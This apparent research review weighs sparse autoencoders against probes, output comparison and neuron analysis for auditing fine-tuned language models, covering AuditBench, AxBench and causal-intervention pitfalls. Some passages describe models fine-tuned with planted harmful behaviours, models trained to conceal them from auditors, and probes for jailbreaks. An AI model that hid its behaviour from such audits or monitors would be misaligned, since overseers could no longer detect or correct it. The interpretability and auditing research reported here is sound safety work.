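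On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, the SAE-based method and the method without an SAE both detected that the model had become harmful. The hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, so the difference appeared on about 17 of the 500 prompts, always in the fine-tuned model. Only the method without an SAE detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE-based method found details specific to finance, such as a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies.

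Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. They found side effects of the training instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The methods could not have found the assumption in the answers, because the researchers checked and none stated it. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. Their hypotheses differed more in style. For the Gemini releases described earlier, the SAE-based method reported that the newer version used more pipe and hyphen characters, while the other method reported that it used more tables. Most customers would find the hypothesis about tables more useful.

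Comparing outputs is the natural starting point for a firm that has fine-tuned a model. It doesn't require access to weights or a dictionary, so it also works for closed models, but the results depend on the choice of prompts.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If a firm already knows what it wants to detect, it can train a probe, which is a classifier that takes the model's activations as input. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in an activation, while an SAE probe uses the strengths of a few features. SAE probes might work better on unfamiliar text, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs has fewer chances to learn coincidental patterns from its training data.

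Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes help on 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page or which sport an athlete played. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then compared performance on new examples with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. An extra option can lower performance because a probe sometimes does well on validation data by luck and is chosen over a better one.

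The team then made the task harder by reducing the training data or making one class rare. The practitioner now chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still didn't improve. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did better than SAE probes both when the training data contained wrong labels and on eight datasets whose test text had been altered, for example by changing its language.

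Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to an audit. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one. The ordinary probe ranked them correctly more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

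Part of the explanation is that the SAE loses information. An ordinary probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored about 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on the new datasets and jailbreaks. The larger drop means it would rank roughly one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the original probe. Testing reconstructions only on familiar text can therefore miss the loss of important information.

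Goodfire's filter for Rakuten is one exception. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, in which SAE probes had a slight advantage because they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach could beat a probe that reads a single token, but did not consistently beat one that learns which tokens to attend to.

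After these results, the Google DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. Its researchers wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that linear probes were already good enough for cheap monitoring. The industry has partly moved the same way. For example, the monitor Goodfire sells through Baseten uses probes.

### AxBench and the reply to it

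The most direct dispute over SAEs concerns *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model into writing about that concept. It takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The benchmark also tests the labels, because the SAE has to detect each concept using the feature labeled with it.

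For detection, the score is again the share of pairs ranked correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. A response with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The average results were:

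| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means, one of the simplest internal methods, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. With 144 example texts per concept, it clearly beat the SAE at both tasks.

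The two SAE rows show that much of the detection problem came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the example texts instead of the labels to pick the best feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good feature for the concept, but an auditor searching by label would often find the wrong one. The improved score is still no better than the score from counting words, though this may be because a language model wrote the example texts and tended to use predictable words.

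The steering scores are very low. Since a response with three ratings of at least 1 scores at least 1, an average of 0.165 means at most about one SAE-steered response in six received no zero ratings. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction can separate two kinds of text very well without having much influence on what the model writes.

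#### What the reply changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active, and looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only features that seemed likely to affect the output, and used the 50 best matches.

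On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model. This is a large improvement on the SAE's original scores of 0.14 to 0.19, though prompting still did better.

But the reply doesn't overturn the original result. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores close to those in AxBench. They got higher scores by testing different features with different labels. Selecting the features accounts for part of the gain, because the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels.

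The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because SAEs were scored on the new concepts and LoRA on the old ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, and they present choosing it separately for each feature as an improvement. But according to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues had already chosen it separately for each concept.

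AxBench measured what happens when one picks a feature at random and trusts its label, while the reply shows that one can find some features that steer well. An auditor's situation is usually closer to AxBench's, because fine-tuning determines which features have changed, and those may not be among the 50 best. The reply does suggest a useful remedy, which is to relabel the features. A firm could do this with its support-ticket categories, much as Jørgensen and Hansen used forum tags.

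Prompting controls a model better than steering does. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a finished product. But this also matters less to an auditor, who steers a model to test whether a feature does what its label suggests, which prompting can't do.

### Looking for the unexpected

Supporters of SAEs can accept most of these results because an SAE learns its features without being told what to look for. An auditor can read through the features that changed and might notice a problem that no one suspected. A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it detects, so someone must have thought of the problem first.

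In Smith and colleagues' data, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers weren't sure they would have noticed this with ordinary probes alone. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe's excellent result depended partly on the SAE.

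However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results finding such flaws without an SAE. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni's team trained an ordinary probe and read the pretraining texts that activated it most strongly. With this method, auditors still need two sets of examples to compare, but they don't have to guess what is wrong with them.

In open-ended searches, SAEs compete mainly with other methods that, unlike probes, don't need a target. In the output comparison, a language model that read the outputs of two models did about as well as an SAE. AuditBench's agent also didn't know which behaviour to look for, and SAE features gave it little help. Minder and colleagues used model internals without an SAE, identifying the purpose of narrow fine-tuning from average activation differences. The best SAE result in this kind of search comes from Wu and Che's reference atlas,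 but they chose their prompts knowing the answer.

Nearly all this evidence comes from planted behaviours. Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, so these tests may make audits look easier than they are. Success also depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

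Models fine-tuned for ordinary business use should be easier to audit in one respect, because they haven't been trained to conceal their behaviour as AuditBench's models were. Before that training, the AuditBench models' answers to direct questions often revealed the behaviour. If a firm's customer-service model has started to flatter customers, a few hundred varied conversations would probably reveal it without an SAE.

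The firm would have more reason to look inside its model if the behaviour might not appear in those conversations. The assumption about the user's gender is the clearest example, since output comparisons missed it completely. An SAE trained on the difference between the two models might reveal such an assumption. A probe might also reveal it, if someone already suspected the assumption and had suitable examples. The published comparisons don't include a case where an SAE found such a problem in an ordinary business model after a thorough search of its outputs had failed.

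## Are the features real parts of the model or products of the dictionary?

An auditor who reports that fine-tuning strengthened "the model's flattery feature" assumes that the model has one. The SAE may instead have divided up the model's activity in a way that another SAE would not. Researchers who retrain SAEs often get different features, and when they test SAEs on artificial data with known features, most designs miss most of those features. They have also checked whether later layers respond to a feature's direction. Changing features changes what models write, but partly random directions can do this almost as well.

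### Does retraining give the same features?

An SAE starts from random directions, so two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that the differences are substantial. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* extends their work by varying the amount of training data.

The researchers compare two dictionaries by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. They do this for the encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, and for the decoder directions, which determine what it adds. This method pairs every feature, even if the best available match is poor, so a strict match also requires the paired directions to be closely aligned.

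The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of features had a strict match, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the 50-million-token SAEs generally reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Their label scores and single-feature probes were often as good too, and sometimes better. These scores therefore can't tell an auditor which of two different dictionaries has the right features. (The 29% isn't an estimate of how many features two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each would share, which could be higher.)

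More data would eventually make the dictionaries agree if the SAEs had the same training objective, the data represented the full range of activations, training found the best solution, and only one set of features could be that solution. The last condition is the doubtful one. Changing the dictionary's size also changes the features, partly through feature splitting. Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a single correct list of features that every good SAE would find.

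Other researchers interpret the instability more favourably. *Diminishing Returns* reports that Lan and colleagues found that different SAEs' features span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small groups of dimensions that do reappear across runs. Separate runs would therefore recover the same region but divide it into different features. This is less reassuring for an auditor looking for rare behaviour, because a rarely active feature contributes little to average reconstruction even if it matters a lot when active.

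### When a second auditor gets a different list

Suppose one auditor's dictionary has a flattery direction, (1, 0), and a formality direction, (0, 1), and fine-tuning adds one unit of flattery. A second auditor's dictionary covers the same plane with (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The second auditor sees two features grow by about 0.71 each, and probably neither is labeled "flattery". Their contributions add up to (1, 0), the same change the first auditor measured, but the auditors disagree about how many features changed and what to call them.

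The second list therefore doesn't refute the first. A fairer check is for the second auditor to remove the first auditor's flattery direction from the running model and see whether this reduces flattery more than removing random directions does. This requires only the vector and the test prompts, not a matching dictionary. The auditors can also compare their predictions about, for example, which kinds of customer the model will flatter. A count such as "fine-tuning changed 40 features" means little outside the dictionary that produced it.

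Two auditors would avoid the disagreement by using the same published dictionary, but they would share its errors. An auditor who trains a new dictionary can measure the problem by training several from different random starts and reporting how many of the important features recur. Training three SAEs for one layer of a small model would take about 36 hours on one A100 at the speed Korznikov and colleagues reported.

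### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, two numbers that an auditor working on a real model wouldn't know.

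For each true feature, they found the most similar direction in the SAE:

recovery of feature i = highest cosine similarity between fᵢ and any SAE direction

A value of 0.8 is far above chance. The best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would typically score about 0.35.

In the easier version, every true feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on the number of active features in each sample, which leaves less room for training to reach alternative solutions.

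In the harder, more realistic version, some features were active in about 6 of every 100 samples and others in only about 3 per million. Explained variance was about 71%, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

These results are a reason for caution about the public dictionaries for Gemma 3, which use JumpReLU. They don't show that those dictionaries contain only 7–9% of Gemma's features, or that TopK would do better on Gemma. The true features in the experiment were independent, whereas concepts in real text often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be even harder, which is plausible, but their main experiment doesn't test this.

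### Dictionaries with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when it can't fully learn its features. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder can still learn when to activate them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
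- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

In the paper's main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Guessing would score 0.50 on the first two tests, so the restricted SAEs kept most of the fully trained SAEs' advantage over chance on both.

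In the label test, a language model predicted from a feature's label which of 100 passages would activate it. The probing test used the single feature that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will separate the classes by luck. For the editing test, the researchers moved selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. They used training to select the features, so even poor features could work if the right combination existed.

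The more detailed results are less damaging to SAEs than the headline figures:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Probing with one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The near-match on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position, but one that starts at right angles to the ideal direction can still turn until its similarity with the ideal is 0.6. It is therefore misleading to call such a dictionary random. Editing was clearly worse when the directions were completely random.

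Label scores also depend on whether the encoder or the feature directions are random. A label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder controls, so features with a trained encoder can get good label scores even if their directions are nearly random. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, while fully trained features averaged 0.90. A good label score is therefore some evidence that the encoder has learned something, but weak evidence that the model uses the feature's direction. Auditors need the direction to be right when they ablate or steer.

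Existing tests can distinguish trained dictionaries from completely frozen ones, at least on reconstruction and editing, but they barely distinguish them from soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues propose that developers of new SAEs publish the restricted versions' scores alongside their own, since beating those scores by a wide margin would be stronger evidence of real learning. They say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They haven't run the test on transcoders or crosscoders, which researchers use in much of their work on circuits and model diffing.

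When Birardi and Paulo swapped one state's features for another's in steering experiments, the model changed its answer far more often than it did in controls that used random features from the same dictionary. This is good evidence that the chosen features affect the output, but it doesn't show that the dictionary's way of dividing the model's activity is the only sensible one. A soft-frozen dictionary might contain features that work equally well.

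#### Models that have learned nothing

An SAE can also find readable features in a transformer with random weights. Researchers who tested this found that the usual average scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned, although some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation.

The text itself may explain part of this result. Every occurrence of "refund" enters a model as the same vector, and a random network largely preserves such regularities. An SAE could then learn a feature for the word even though the network has not been trained. An auditor can test for this by training a second SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and looking for the same feature.

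Model diffing already removes much of this problem. If the auditor runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text, the regularities in the text are the same for both, so any difference between their activations must come from fine-tuning, although the auditor may still describe that difference badly.

### Are neurons readable without a dictionary?

The case for SAEs rests on the idea that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that this is mostly wrong. He works at Goodfire and had helped produce some of the evidence for the older view, including a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes lower its activation,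 according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Cammarata says such mixtures usually come from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron also starts to detect patterns related to those it already detects during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He separately counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron, which he calls poles. About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

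A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi points out that this figure and the later 90% aren't directly comparable. The closest comparison is with GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. With a sample that size, the sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the tools and the standard for a single meaning have changed since 2023.

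#### A more technical test

Goodfire published its technical evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. An AI agent then ran experiments on individual neurons and described them in words. Using these descriptions, a language model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

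However, random text is an easy comparison. A label can pass the test and still miss an unusual second use, which may be the one an auditor cares about most. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Their figure for sparsity comes from one model, so the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models. It measured the share of neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Individual neurons might become easier to read in larger models while a full explanation of each output becomes longer.

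#### Reservations

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the examples still seem to him to mix meanings. One can tell a story that connects the meanings of the "do it yourself" neuron, for example, but an auditor who knew it only as an "iy" detector would misread what it does.

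According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that one can guarantee a complete account of a neuron, since its role may depend on which other neurons are active with it. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. *Media Monitor* (2026) gives both views in its summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know each neuron's main function without knowing how billions of connections work together.

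#### What it would mean for SAE vendors

If Cammarata is right, a firm could audit an MLP without training an SAE, and two auditors would always be examining the same units. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder the neurons, so the firm could compare each one directly with its counterpart in the base model. A neuron's meaning might still have changed, and someone would have to label it again. Vendors would then have less reason to sell dictionaries and more reason to sell labels and automated experiments. Goodfire's Silico product runs experiments, so the company has a commercial interest in this argument as well as expertise.

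The older evidence for preferring features to neurons has also weakened. In the research on subject-verb agreement described earlier, far fewer SAE features than neurons were needed to explain the behaviour. But with a better way to trace influence through MLP neurons, other researchers controlled a model's behaviour on a standard test of the same skill using about 100 neurons, roughly the number of features in the earlier work.

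But the argument covers only part of a model, because the residual stream has no neurons and reading it still requires some method of choosing directions. Goodfire's Dan Balsam expects different tools for different parts of the model, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but would use groups of directions for the residual stream and break attention down by its weights. A vendor with only an SAE dictionary could lose much of its MLP business and still be useful for other parts of the model.

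### Useful without being the model's own unit

The evidence fits the moderate view that a feature can be a good measuring device even if the model doesn't use it as a unit. Similarly, a price index measures inflation even though no shop charges it and a different basket of goods would give a somewhat different number.

Neither Rakuten's filter nor a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning requires the features to be real parts of the model. The filter needs features that identify personal data in new messages, and it would work just as well if a retrained SAE split the same information differently. The comparison needs a dictionary that represents both models well enough to show the change.

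An auditor could report how much activity along a stated direction rose on refund conversations after fine-tuning, and how much less the model flattered customers when that direction was removed. A second auditor with the vector, the prompts and access to both the original and fine-tuned models could check those measurements, even if another dictionary contained different features. An auditor who says that the model "has" a flattery feature, or that fine-tuning created one, is making a stronger claim and should at least check that it still holds after retraining the dictionary.

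## When does a feature or circuit explain why a model behaved as it did?

A feature explains a decision only if the model normally uses it to reach that decision, and showing this takes far more than showing that the feature was active. An invented case makes the difference concrete. A lender fine-tunes an open chat model to assess small loans. The model reads an application and answers "approve" or "decline". It declines 30% of applicants from the north of the country and 20% of everyone else. An auditor notices that a feature labelled "legal caution" is often active when the model declines a northerner, and could make four claims, each harder to support than the one before:

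1. The feature is active in these cases.
2. Suppressing it changes the decision.
3. It is the route by which the model normally decides.
4. Fine-tuning created that route.

All the figures for the lender below are invented too.

### The feature is active

The auditor needs the feature's activation on past applications, including those the model approved. If the feature was active for 240 of 300 declined northerners and 560 of 700 approved northerners, the rate is 80% in both groups and the feature doesn't help predict the decision. The auditor should also measure the activation at the last token before the answer. Once the model has begun a rejection letter, the legal phrases in the letter could activate the feature, and the activation would then be a result of the decision.

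A feature that is much more common among declined applicants may only correlate with the model's decision, not cause it. For example, people without a credit record might attach a notarised letter instead, and this might be more common in the north. The letter would activate the feature, while the missing record would make the model decline. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about refusals in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Even if activations at one layer predict refusal accurately, an earlier layer may represent something else that influences both those activations and the refusal.

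To rule out such correlates, the auditor can give the model each application twice, changing only the address. If the decline rate still differs, the address itself affects the decision, and the auditor has learned this without an SAE. If the feature's activation also differs, the address affects the feature, but the feature may still have no effect on the decision.

### Suppressing the feature changes the decision

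The auditor now sets the feature to zero and runs the applications again. It helps to record a margin as well as the answer:

margin = score for "decline" − score for "approve"

The model declines when the margin is positive. A small push can reverse a close decision, so a count of reversed answers partly reflects how close the decisions were.

Suppose suppressing a feature makes the model reject 20% of northern applicants instead of 30%. The main rival explanation is that the suppression damaged the model generally. If the rejection rate for everyone else also fell by ten points, the suppression made the model more lenient with everybody and left the gap unchanged. The auditor should therefore also test the suppression on other applicants and on applications with an obvious right answer, and compare the results with those from suppressing random features of similar strength.

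These controls can still miss whether neurons carry information about the particular question, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The experiment gave a very small model ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 influential neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on, and they probably carried no information about the particular city.

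The lender's auditor can copy this control by changing only the address on a northern application, then replacing the feature's value on the original with its value on the changed version. If the two values are the same, the feature can't carry the effect of the address at that point, even if setting it to zero changes the model's output a lot. If the replacement closes the gap, the auditor has good evidence for the second claim.

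#### Activations outside their normal range

A replacement value can be normal by itself and still produce an abnormal activation. For example, if a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that SAE reconstructions and two other common methods shift activations away from normal ones. They consider a shift harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. It becomes a problem if it triggers computation that the model doesn't normally perform, because the expected answer may then come from the wrong mechanism.

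In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed activations outside their usual range. They then turned the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them. The obvious check, measuring how far an altered activation was from normal ones, did little to identify these interventions. On one of the two tasks, the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal than the others, by two common measures of distance.

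A better check was to keep later neurons within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision remained. This worked well when individual neurons had gone outside that range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% for one grammar test in Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the genuine direction. An auditor therefore has little reason to assume that most successful interventions are spurious. Spurious success is more likely when the auditor searches for any direction that changes the answer. In the models with hidden pathways, 81–100% of such searches' successes on one task came from pathways of the kinds that drove individual neurons out of range. None of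 these tests ablated SAE features, so the rates could differ in an SAE audit.

### The model normally decides by this route

For the third claim, the auditor has to show that the address raises the feature in ordinary runs, that this increase changes the margin, and that the resulting change accounts for the address's total effect on the margin. Suppose changing the address raises the feature by 2, and each unit adds 0.6 to the margin. The effect through the feature is then 1.2. If changing the address raises the margin by 3 in total, 60% of the effect comes through other routes, and "legal caution" is at best part of the explanation.

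#### Success through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can produce exactly the expected result by a path the model doesn't normally use. The method in question, subspace patching, copies part of an activation from one run into another along a chosen direction. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

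output = 2 × second value + third value

The output always equals x. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third passes x to the output.

If we run the network with x = 1 but copy in the value from a run with x = 5 along a direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third value, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed.

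They found a similar case in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%.

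Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to the third value in the toy network, which is supposed to be genuine, and only 20% of its effect remained. The test can therefore reject a correct answer. The GPT-2 direction also reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may contribute to the choice, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely reverses the choice alone.

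The reply rebuts the objection based on the removal test, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer failed in GPT-2. An auditor can make the same comparison. If copying one feature's value from another application changes the decision, but copying the whole activation at the same place doesn't, the model probably doesn't normally use that feature there to make the decision. The risk of being misled by patching seems smaller in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found a direction that reversed the choice in 74.8% of cases and kept most of its effect under the removal test. Many SAEs take the residual stream as input, although the directions in this dispute came from methods other than SAEs.

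#### Compensation by other components

An ablation can also make an important feature look unimportant. Suppose "legal caution" contributes 2 to a margin of 3, and a later, normally inactive component adds 1.5 when the feature is ablated. The margin falls only to 2.5, so the model still declines. Yavuz cites earlier research that found this behaviour in real models, including attention heads that take over when others are ablated. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that the feature plays no part.

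If the auditor suppresses the feature and lets later components respond, the margin drops by 0.5, which is the change the lender would see from suppressing it in the live model. The margin drops by 2 if the auditor instead holds later components at their original values, and this measures what the feature contributed to the original decision. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives one without saying which could mislead the lender.

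#### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. No network in their experiments had exactly one explanation.

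This may overstate the problem for language models, since networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations. But the problem still occurs in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits in a language model that both performed a task perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their combined parts.

Yavuz studied this question in response to a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz altered groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and reversed the model's preference on 28 of 32 questions. For 17 of those 28, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, either of which could reverse the preference alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's initial confidence was low (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was higher),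 though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

The lender's model could likewise have a second feature, say "regional default risk", that is strong enough on its own to make it decline. Removing either feature alone would then leave the decision unchanged, while removing both would reverse it, so the auditor should test likely alternatives separately and together. As Joshi and colleagues put it, patching can establish that changing a component is sufficient to alter the behaviour, but not that the component is necessary or the only one that can alter it.

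### Fine-tuning created the route

The rival to the fourth claim is that the route was already there. Research on emergent misalignment gives this rival some weight, because fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen features that a model already has. The auditor therefore has to run the same tests on the base model, with the same lending instructions in the prompt. It is best to test the two links of the route separately:

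| Invented measurement | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the feature when only the address changes | 0.1 | 2 |
| Rise in the margin for each added unit of the feature | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rise in the margin by this route | 0.06 | 1.2 |

In these figures, the caution feature already pushed the base model towards declining, and fine-tuning made the feature respond to the north. If the feature had risen by 2 in both models and the second link had gone from 0 to 0.6, fine-tuning would have created the link between caution and declining. If both columns were the same, the route would predate fine-tuning, and cleaning the lender's training data might do little good. The comparison assumes that the feature's direction represents the same thing in both models, which the auditor would have to check.

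Even a clear difference between the two models doesn't show which training examples caused it. The lender could retrain the model without the suspected examples, or with the addresses shuffled among applicants, and see whether the first link disappears. Several runs of each would be better than one, because training results vary. No public audit appears to have tested all four claims for a single feature.

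### Stating the assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for evidence to single out one causal explanation among its rivals. In the lender's case, one such assumption is that no backup responded to the ablation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers rarely state these conditions and instead offer good test scores as if they proved the causal claim. They list four assumptions behind causal claims based on SAEs:

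- Dictionary basis recoverability: the SAE has found the model's true features, not an arbitrary alternative set.
- Feature atomicity: a feature doesn't break down into simpler ones.
- Monosemanticity: each feature stands for one coherent concept.
- Feature completeness: the SAE has captured every feature that affects the behaviour.

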